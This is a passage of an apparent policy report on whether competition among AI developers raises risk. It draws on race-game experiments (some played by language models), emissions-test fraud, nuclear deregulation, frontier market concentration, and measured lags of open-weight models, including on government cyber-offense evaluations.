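The predictions come from an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In its standard version, players almost completely abandon Unsafe between 60% and 90%. People behaved the same way at both levels, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that they would be more careful at 90%. In the version of the model that best fits the data, earnings have very little effect on which strategies spread. This is also a reason for caution about the formal race models, which assume that developers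 respond precisely to changes in risk and reward.

People took more risks when the maximum was 10% than when it was 60%, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results, and the groups played at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The researchers measured attitude to risk by having people choose among six gambles before the race, and it didn't predict Unsafe choices.

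In analyses they had not planned, the researchers looked at players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe. These players' odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This looks like the conditional restraint in some formal models, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. However, in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

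The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

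Every player in the experiment had exactly one rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful, let alone whether adding a fifth company increases the danger more than adding a third. A setback could hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and everyone else.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three small Gemini models. For people, it was 56%.

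GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but an average doesn't show how individual races were played. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found that people produced all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is much closer to the theory than anything people did.

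The study also extended the race to three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models that each played against copies of themselves:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies joined the race. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 55% of the time in separate two-player races, but those races did not match the setup of the larger ones, so the comparison does not show the effect of adding a third company. The researchers caution against treating any of these figures as an effect of group size.

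One reason is that adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies divide a fixed benefit of 4 units per round, and choosing Safe costs 1 unit. If everyone chooses Safe, each company nets 1 unit when there are two companies, 0.33 when there are three, and −0.2 when there are five. Something similar may happen in a real market as more firms share the same customers, but an experiment would have to vary profits and the number of rivals separately to show which one matters. There were also only 180 of these larger races, ten for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

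It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52% to 61%. In another test, retelling the same game as different stories produced rates of Unsafe play between 0% and about 33%.

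Instructions had much larger effects than the number of companies did. In the models tested this way, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

### Emissions tests: rivals make garages more lenient

A better test of competition needs markets where the number of rivals really differs, such as vehicle inspection in New York State. The state licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer this way also loses repair work worth far more than the test.

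Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighborhood, and the year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

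Garages didn't choose their locations at random, and cars in crowded areas might differ in ways the data don't capture. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's police cars. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby and, if anything, fell.

A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars gives even stronger evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's onboard computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished its checks. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on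 newer ones. If areas with more rivals had cleaner cars or better mechanics, newer cars should have passed more often too.

In the same study, the first rival had about three times the average effect on leniency, which kept rising until a garage had about five or six rivals. Risk follows a similar pattern in Gan's calibration of the AI race, with the largest jump when a single developer gains its first competitor. Garages in their first year of testing responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones, although new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than average. New entrants have few loyal customers, and these garages couldn't attract any with low prices.

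The main weakness is that Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from patterns in pass rates and did not observe it directly. Competition is also far from the only cause of fraud. They cite studies estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York passed through fraud.

Other industries show related behavior. Bennett and colleagues describe a study in which bond-rating agencies gave higher ratings after a third agency entered the market. In another study, competing liver-transplant centers put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because rival centers did the same, patients' health ended up about the same as if every center had been honest.

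### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Evidence from the American nuclear industry seems to support the opposite conclusion. Until the late 1990s, most reactors belonged to local monopolies whose prices the states regulated. After several states opened their electricity markets, utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners.

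Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared changes in safety at the transferred reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This difference-in-differences design removes nationwide trends and fixed differences between plants. Hausman later published the study in a journal as *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

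After a transfer, unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by 35%. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. These estimates are imprecise, and for unplanned power changes the data are also compatible with a rise of about 6%. But the transferred reactors were running more of the time, which gave them more chances to have an accident. Adjusted for output, unplanned power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%, both statistically significant.

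Hausman attributes this to accidents having become more expensive for the owners. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit each day the plant is shut. A regulated utility, by contrast, could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Much of the maintenance that keeps a plant running also makes it safer.

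In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they saw as problems in the earlier research's data and methods, they found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't visibly make them more dangerous.

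The comparison group is also a problem. The plants that utilities later gave up had produced less electricity beforehand, partly because a few had been shut for long periods, so some might have improved under any owner. This is less of a concern because their earlier safety records were not significantly different from those of the other plants.

The study doesn't isolate competition, which is the larger difficulty in applying it to the question of how many AI developers there should be. Reactors got new owners and new financial incentives at almost the same time, and Hausman could not separate their effects. Some of the new owners also ran several reactors and could share expertise between them. Entergy, one of the larger owners, flew a specialist and his equipment from one plant to another to repair a generator. The apparent gains could be due as much to common ownership as to market prices.

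### Why the direction differs

One possible explanation is who bears the harm. An unplanned shutdown costs a reactor's owner money, while the pollution from a car that should have failed harms other people. This explanation fits both industries and the theoretical result that firms compete on safety when accidents hurt their own business. In the race game, however, the harm fell entirely on the winner, and people took the risk more than half the time, even when the risk could reach 90%. Making a firm pay for its accidents may therefore not be enough to prevent risk-taking when the firm is also afraid of losing.

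A second candidate, whether buyers can see how safe a product is, seems to matter less than what buyers want. Economists often expect competition to improve whatever customers can observe, but that doesn't explain these cases. People who buy electricity can't tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one, yet reactor safety didn't get worse. Drivers can see how strict a garage is, and they prefer a lenient one. R ​ivals had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, but this exception fits the explanation because luxury-car owners are less likely to switch garages.

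The role of regulators is harder to judge because both industries had inspectors. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one at every facility, and took away or suspended 175 licenses. Garages cheated anyway, mostly on the cars where cheating was easiest. In the nuclear industry, some inspectors work permanently at the plants, and an owner can't hide an unplanned power change because meters record the electricity going to the grid. The useful distinction between the two industries may be how easily an inspector can catch a violation.

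In a summary of the nuclear research, Hausman (2014) says the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants and might not hold under weaker rules. The study itself can't test this, because the same federal regulator oversaw every reactor. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, offers some indirect support, finding that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have made the plants safer, but the plants that received them may also have differed in other ways. The result does hold after many statistical controls.

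The evidence fits both explanations, who bears the harm and how easily inspectors can detect it. Two well-studied industries aren't enough to tell which is right, especially since reactors and garages differ in so many other ways. The explanations may also depend on each other. For example, a reactor's owner loses money after a safety failure partly because the regulator can keep the plant closed.

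### What carries over to frontier AI

Competition could make AI models more reliable but less strict about misuse. If a model often crashes or deletes a customer's files, the failure resembles a reactor shutdown. The customer can switch to another developer, so competition should encourage the developer to fix the problem. Helping a customer do something dangerous is more like a fraudulent emissions test. The customer will see a refusal as a defect, and a developer that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't.

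The results on new garages are a reason to worry about entrants in particular. A new AI company with few customers may have more to gain from loosening its safeguards than an established one. But the effect may be weaker among AI companies because they can also compete on price and quality, whereas New York's new garages mostly couldn't.

Hausman's warning about plants close to shutting down may also apply to developers. An owner who expects no future profits has less reason to pay for repairs. A developer that is running out of money, or that expects to drop out of the race, could be in the same position. The experimental evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is too limited to add much support.

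Nuclear plant owners also have a stake in one another's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators realized that one bad plant could get all of them closed, and they set up their own organization to inspect plants and share good practice. US law reinforces this stake through a shared insurance pool. As of 2010, an accident at any plant could cost every operator about $112 million for each reactor it owned. Competition among reactors under these arrangements is weak evidence about competition among AI developers without them.

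None of the real industries had a single large prize for finishing first, either. When one reactor shuts down, for example, another doesn't win the whole electricity market. In the formal models, such a prize is a large part of why rivals are careless. The race game does include a prize, but it is only £2, which is a poor proxy for leadership of the AI industry.

The greatest limitation of these studies is that they count frequent, bounded harms. An average reactor had slightly fewer than one unplanned power change a year, which gave Hausman enough events to compare. There would be no such record of AI catastrophes. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 78% chance of five years without one. If competition doubled each developer's risk to 2%, that chance would still be 60%. An observer could therefore learn very little from five years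 without a catastrophe about which risk was the true one.

Researchers can count smaller incidents instead, but this works only if the measures that prevent them also prevent disasters. Hausman assumes this is broadly true of reactors, with spent fuel storage and security against intruders as possible exceptions, because neglecting them might not interrupt electricity sales. A frontier developer under pressure from rivals could likewise fix the bugs that drive customers away but neglect to protect its model weights from theft, so that its incident count fell while the chance of a disaster rose.

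## Market data: how concentrated frontier development is

Any plan that depends on there being few frontier developers requires knowing how many there are. Counts for 2025 and 2026 range from three to more than twenty, depending on what researchers measure. Some measures of concentration have risen while others have fallen.

### The standard index and what it leaves out

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000. A monopolist scores 10,000. Three equal firms score

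10,000 × [(1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²] ≈ 3,333.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case three. Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have called a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. The threshold used to be 2,500. Five equal-sized firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal-sized firms now counts as highly concentrated if it has five or fewer.

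An index based on revenue doesn't measure how many companies could produce a dangerous model. Suppose one company earns 91% of an industry's revenue and nine others earn 1% each. The index is 8,290, about the same as for 1.2 equal firms, but a regulator would have ten companies to watch. Three equal firms would score only about 3,333, even though the regulator would have fewer companies to watch. A developer that gives its models away may have almost no revenue. A company also has no sales from a model it has built but not released, which could be its most dangerous.

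### Different measures of the same industry

| What is measured | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 developers |
| Market shares in language-model services, early 2026 | about 2,090 | 5 developers |
| Computing power of five leading developers, end of 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 developers |
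| The same computing power as a share of the world's AI computing | at least 325 | at most 31 users |
| Frontier models released in early 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

*Artificial Intelligence* takes its developer and country figures from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The list's definition of "frontier" is broad enough to include 164 models from 2025 alone, so many of the developers on it are well behind the leaders. The country figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. No provider had as much as a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic, but the data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly.

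*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition among language models, finds that the index fell by 54% in three years, from 4,558 in early 2023. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The study calls the market moderately concentrated, which would be right under the old threshold of 2,500 but not under the current one. The top four companies still had 81% of the market.

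The measured concentration of computing power depends on where the market's boundary is drawn. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. If these five are the whole market, the index is 2,219. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s. The five have about 38% of that total and contribute only 325 points to an index of all AI computing.

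That boundary may soon matter less. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. Growth like that can't continue for long unless the whole industry speeds up too, and the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centers.

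These measures don't cover who owns the computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the ones they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So ownership of the hardware became more concentrated while the market for models became less so.

The same dataset can make the market look concentrated or unconcentrated, depending on the measure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships among 1,204 organizations that make, train or adapt models. Its concentration index is only 360, equivalent to 28 organizations with equal shares. However, the top tenth of the organizations account for 85% of the relationships. The paper describes the supply chain as highly concentrated and says that weighting organizations by revenue would probably raise the index.

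### Models above the legal thresholds

Regulators mostly don't use market shares to decide whom to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or clearly will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* summary.

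By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold and another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33 had estimates above California's 10^26, and one of those estimates was speculative. The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. (By coincidence, 12 companies also published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, though not necessarily the same 12.)

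*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many will be well behind the frontier. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, is above the threshold, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that outperformed it. An approval process designed for a dozen models a year would therefore need a threshold that rises over time, or most of its effort would go to models that are no longer unusual.

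### Training costs and the natural monopoly dispute

In a natural monopoly, one firm can produce the entire output for less than two firms could, however they divided the work. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Building a second one would be a waste, and if the two factories competed on price, neither would earn back what it cost to build.

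Frontier AI looks similar, because training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue on these grounds that governments should act before the market consolidates, for example by regulating prices or by funding competitors or a public alternative. Korinek and Vipra add economies of scope to the economies of scale in their earlier paper. Economies of scope arise when a company can make several products more cheaply together than separately, as when one model both writes code and summarizes documents.

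*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* offers some evidence of economies of scale. In its data, a model that cost 10% more to train was only about 4% more expensive to use, which the study attributes to developers spreading training costs over more customers.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training should be judged against the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and of running OpenAI's models for users at around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Those numbers still fit the strict definition of a natural monopoly, since one company would spend $6 billion, while two companies sharing the same customers would together spend $7 billion. But the extra $1 billion is small enough for a second company to make money.

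The $1 billion in this comparison covers only one training run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and according to Epoch AI, about half of its computing power went to research and training. That suggests it spent roughly $8 billion on computing for this work, or about 60% of the year's revenue, not counting researchers' pay. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Goldstein and Salib point out that the leading companies are losing money because they are investing so heavily, so the losses don't show that earlier models were unprofitable. But a newcomer would have to match much of that investment to reach the frontier and stay there.

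Few organizations can afford to build frontier models, but newcomers can still join them. In 2017, Google had more money and computing power than any startup, and its researchers had just invented the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding. The cost seems to keep out universities and most companies while still allowing a handful of very rich companies to keep challenging each other.

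### How cheap is imitation?

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that a company can compete with frontier developers without reaching the frontier itself. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. They write that railroads would have had little monopoly power if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the 19th century.

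They estimate that the cost of training halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $595 million in six months, $354 million in a year and $125 million in two years. Falling costs alone therefore don't support their claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap.

A follower can save much more by settling for a slightly worse model, because performance follows a power law in which each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. A follower can also use methods that others have published. The $5 million for V3 leaves out the research that led to it. Goldstein and Salib argue that this hardly matters because anyone can now repeat the training at that price, but the cost of research does matter for the next model if the companies doing that research keep it secret.

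Imitation may also depend on inputs that governments and frontier developers can restrict. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the US government and American developers moved in November 2026 to cut Chinese companies off from three such inputs: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which the companies had used to train their own. If those measures work, followers will need more time and money, and DeepSeek's low costs will be a poor guide to future costs.

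The market data for 2026 partly support both sides. In July, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the traffic on OpenRouter, so many customers there seem to find a cheap model that trails the frontier good enough. But Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, largely because of demand for coding and agents. Customers wouldn't have paid that much if they thought a free model could do the same work. Imitators appear to compete strongly for routine tasks but much less for the newest ones, where new dangers are most likely to appear first.

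### User data and the rewards of being first

The other part of the case for natural monopoly is a feedback loop. A popular product collects more data from its users, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer drive progress. Developers now make models more capable mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce resources are good problems and virtual environments to practice in, which a company's engineers can build without any users. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

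Recent figures mostly support Goldstein and Salib. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, which gave OpenAI far more data than a newcomer could collect, but OpenAI's market share had roughly halved in three years. DeepSeek gained its share without a large base of users to learn from. Goldstein and Salib note that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by guiding people through them.

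Money might drive a similar loop. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how access to computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund the next round of data centers. Large firms can also reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Anthropic's growth fits this account, since its revenue has let it sign contracts for several gigawatts of additional computing. It also rents a whole data center from SpaceX, a competitor. But Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when this growth began, so the loop can help a challenger as well as the leader.

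Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that some market power is useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, for the idea that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from what they invent. Frontier AI may be close to that point, because a developer can charge high prices for its best model for a few months before cheaper ones catch up. They therefore advise governments to do nothing about concentration for now, and particularly oppose utility-style regulation of AI companies' prices and quality.

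Goldstein and Salib's evidence on prices is strong. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input for its o3 model in early 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. But the conditions that help innovation may harm safety. High profits that last only until imitators arrive are a reward for being first, and in Gan's model of the AI race, such rewards are a large part of why developers hurry. Goldstein and Salib write about prices and progress, and they don't consider whether progress could be too fast.

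They also describe a possible future with few developers but no market power. By 2045, four companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition limits their profit to 1% of that. A safety regulator would have only four companies to inspect, even though an antitrust agency would have little reason to object.

### The United States and China

In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models on Epoch AI's list and American ones released 68. China looks at least equal to the United States by number of models, but not by computing power.

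In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, calculated how much power the computers could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the center holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. The estimate for the Chinese center ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

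One site can't represent a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may be slightly larger than Horinger. But chip production also suggests a gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. A Russian article, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites the *South China Morning Post* for an estimate that this foreign capacity equals 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is 12 times what Horinger has, so comparing only domestic data centers makes China look weaker than it is. But it is only about as much as Meta's frontier AI division was using at the end of 2025, and other governments could cut it off.

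Rankings of models can hide this gap in computing power because they compare each developer's best model, not how many copies of it the developer can run or how many experiments it can do. Rankings may be the better guide to the risk of misuse, since a criminal needs only one capable model and enough chips to run it. Computing power probably matters more in a race to automate AI research, where a developer with ten times as many chips could run far more automated researchers.

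### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, published in December, argues that the structure of the AI market isn't settled. He sorts its possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one:

| | Models are interchangeable | Models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Building one takes a lot of capital | Brent Crude AI | Big AI |
| Building one takes little capital | Generic AI | Specialized Frontiers |

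Gahntz is interested in who will profit, especially in Europe, but the same scenarios can also show where a strategy for containing AI risk could rely on concentration.

Relying on concentration works best in the Big AI scenario, in which each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last. Only a few companies can keep up, so a government that oversaw those companies would cover all frontier development. According to Gahntz, this is also the only scenario that justifies the current valuations of frontier developers. Their investors are in effect betting on it, as is anyone who expects the number of developers to stay small.

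In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them. A regulator would still have few companies to deal with. But one company's restraint would achieve very little, because its customers could switch to an equivalent model the same day. Restricted release would work only if all the producers agreed to it, so a common rule would matter more here than under Big AI.

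Specialized Frontiers would make concentration much less useful for containing risk. General-purpose models become largely interchangeable, and companies with unusual data or close ties to an industry lead in their own fields. If only three companies, say, developed the best models for designing proteins, a regulator could focus on them. But it would first have to know which fields were dangerous, and new developers could keep appearing because the cost of entry is low.

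Under Generic AI, training becomes cheap and many companies catch up with the frontier, so the strategy can't rely on there being only a few developers. It could still rely on the suppliers of chips and computing power, since they do well in all four scenarios.

The 2026 data fit the top row of the table better than the bottom one, because reaching the frontier costs so much. It is harder to say whether models are becoming interchangeable, because open-weight models dominate OpenRouter while Anthropic's revenue is rising fast. A single capability may pass through more than one scenario as it ages. A few rich companies control it until cheap models can match it, after which nobody does. How much a regulator can achieve before then depends on how long other developers take to catch up.

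### How many parties a regulator has to reach

In 2026, three or four companies are developing the newest AI capabilities. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. A rule covering every model above the European threshold would have applied to at least twelve developers by mid-2025. Some of them are in China and one is in Saudi Arabia, so no single government has authority over them all.

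A government might find it easier to work through suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that concentration rises sharply further up the supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins a chip's processor to its memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Restricting what these companies sell can limit the number of developers and how fast they grow, but a chip supplier can't tell whether its customers are training their models carefully.

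Market shares don't measure risk either. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five leading developers, and because the index squares each share, it has only an eighth of OpenAI's weight, but an accident there could be just as bad. The index would also stay at 2,219 if all five companies dismissed their safety researchers.

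## How long a lead over other developers lasts

If capabilities spread beyond frontier developers, as Howard argued they will, the value of rules that bind only those developers depends on how long the spread takes. In 2026, researchers measured delays of two to eight months, depending on which models and abilities they compared. Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders have to do in that time.

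### How capabilities spread

Another developer can catch up by training an equally capable model itself. This is usually the slowest way to catch up, although falling training costs make it easier and published research saves newcomers from repeating other people's failed experiments.

Distillation is faster, because a follower that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't need to know how the original developer produced them. But the follower needs access to the stronger model, so distillation generally can't begin until that model has customers. Distillation also works best for abilities that show up in the answers. If a model refuses to write attack code, a follower has little attack code to learn from.

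Theft can eliminate the delay. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fit in 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A thief would need powerful servers to run a model that size, but could rent them. Measurements of the delay leave out stolen models because thieves have no reason to announce what they have.

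The simplest way for capabilities to spread is open release, which also passes on whatever the developer gained by other routes. A company might spend heavily to catch up, but once it publishes its model's weights, everyone else gets the model for free. A frontier developer's lead over the rest of the world therefore lasts only until the first company to catch up publishes its weights, however far behind the others are.

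### More access and more ability at the same time

Leading developers may keep their advantage even as costs fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, can reach higher levels of capability with the computing power they already have.

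Suppose a dangerous capability takes 80 units of computing power to train. A leader with 100 units can build it, but a follower with 10 can't. If new methods make training ten times as efficient, the capability takes only 8 units and the follower can build it too. But the leader can now do with 100 units what used to take 1,000, so it can build capabilities that the follower still can't.

The leader may therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even though other developers eventually match each of its capabilities. This spread matters for misuse because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest developers, which will probably encounter new dangers first, should test for them and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for the same capabilities to become widely available.

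### Lags on general tests

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's upgrade of K3, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. K3 had been 95 days behind, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind.

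An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. None had been by December 3, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that date.

The best open-weight models come from China. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on December 1. If the United States had banned its companies from releasing open weights, anyone could still have downloaded a Chinese model about three months closer to the frontier than Ergo.

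Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, and it later put it at four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, got a similar result using the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months. By the time open models catch up, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

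CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates a longer lead than Epoch AI does. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The estimates may differ partly because they use different tests, and partly because CAISI evaluated one model while Epoch AI averages over whichever open-weight model was best at the time.

All these estimates measure the lead from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its true lead is three months longer than the estimate. But outsiders can't use those three months to prepare unless the company tells them what the model can do.

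### Why dangerous abilities can have a different lag

General benchmarks mostly measure abilities that customers pay for, so developers who are behind have good reason to work on those abilities. They may put less effort into skills such as breaking into computer networks, or find them harder to copy. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but it did far worse than the leading American models at attacking software in a joint British and American government test. The Decoder reports that the test included 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and that K3 failed at the hardest levels of exploiting them. It suggests distillation as a possible reason.

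The lag also depends on the kind of attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short tasks, each testing particular hacking skills. It also runs longer tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

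GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so followers seem to have been catching up. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks a hacking skill.

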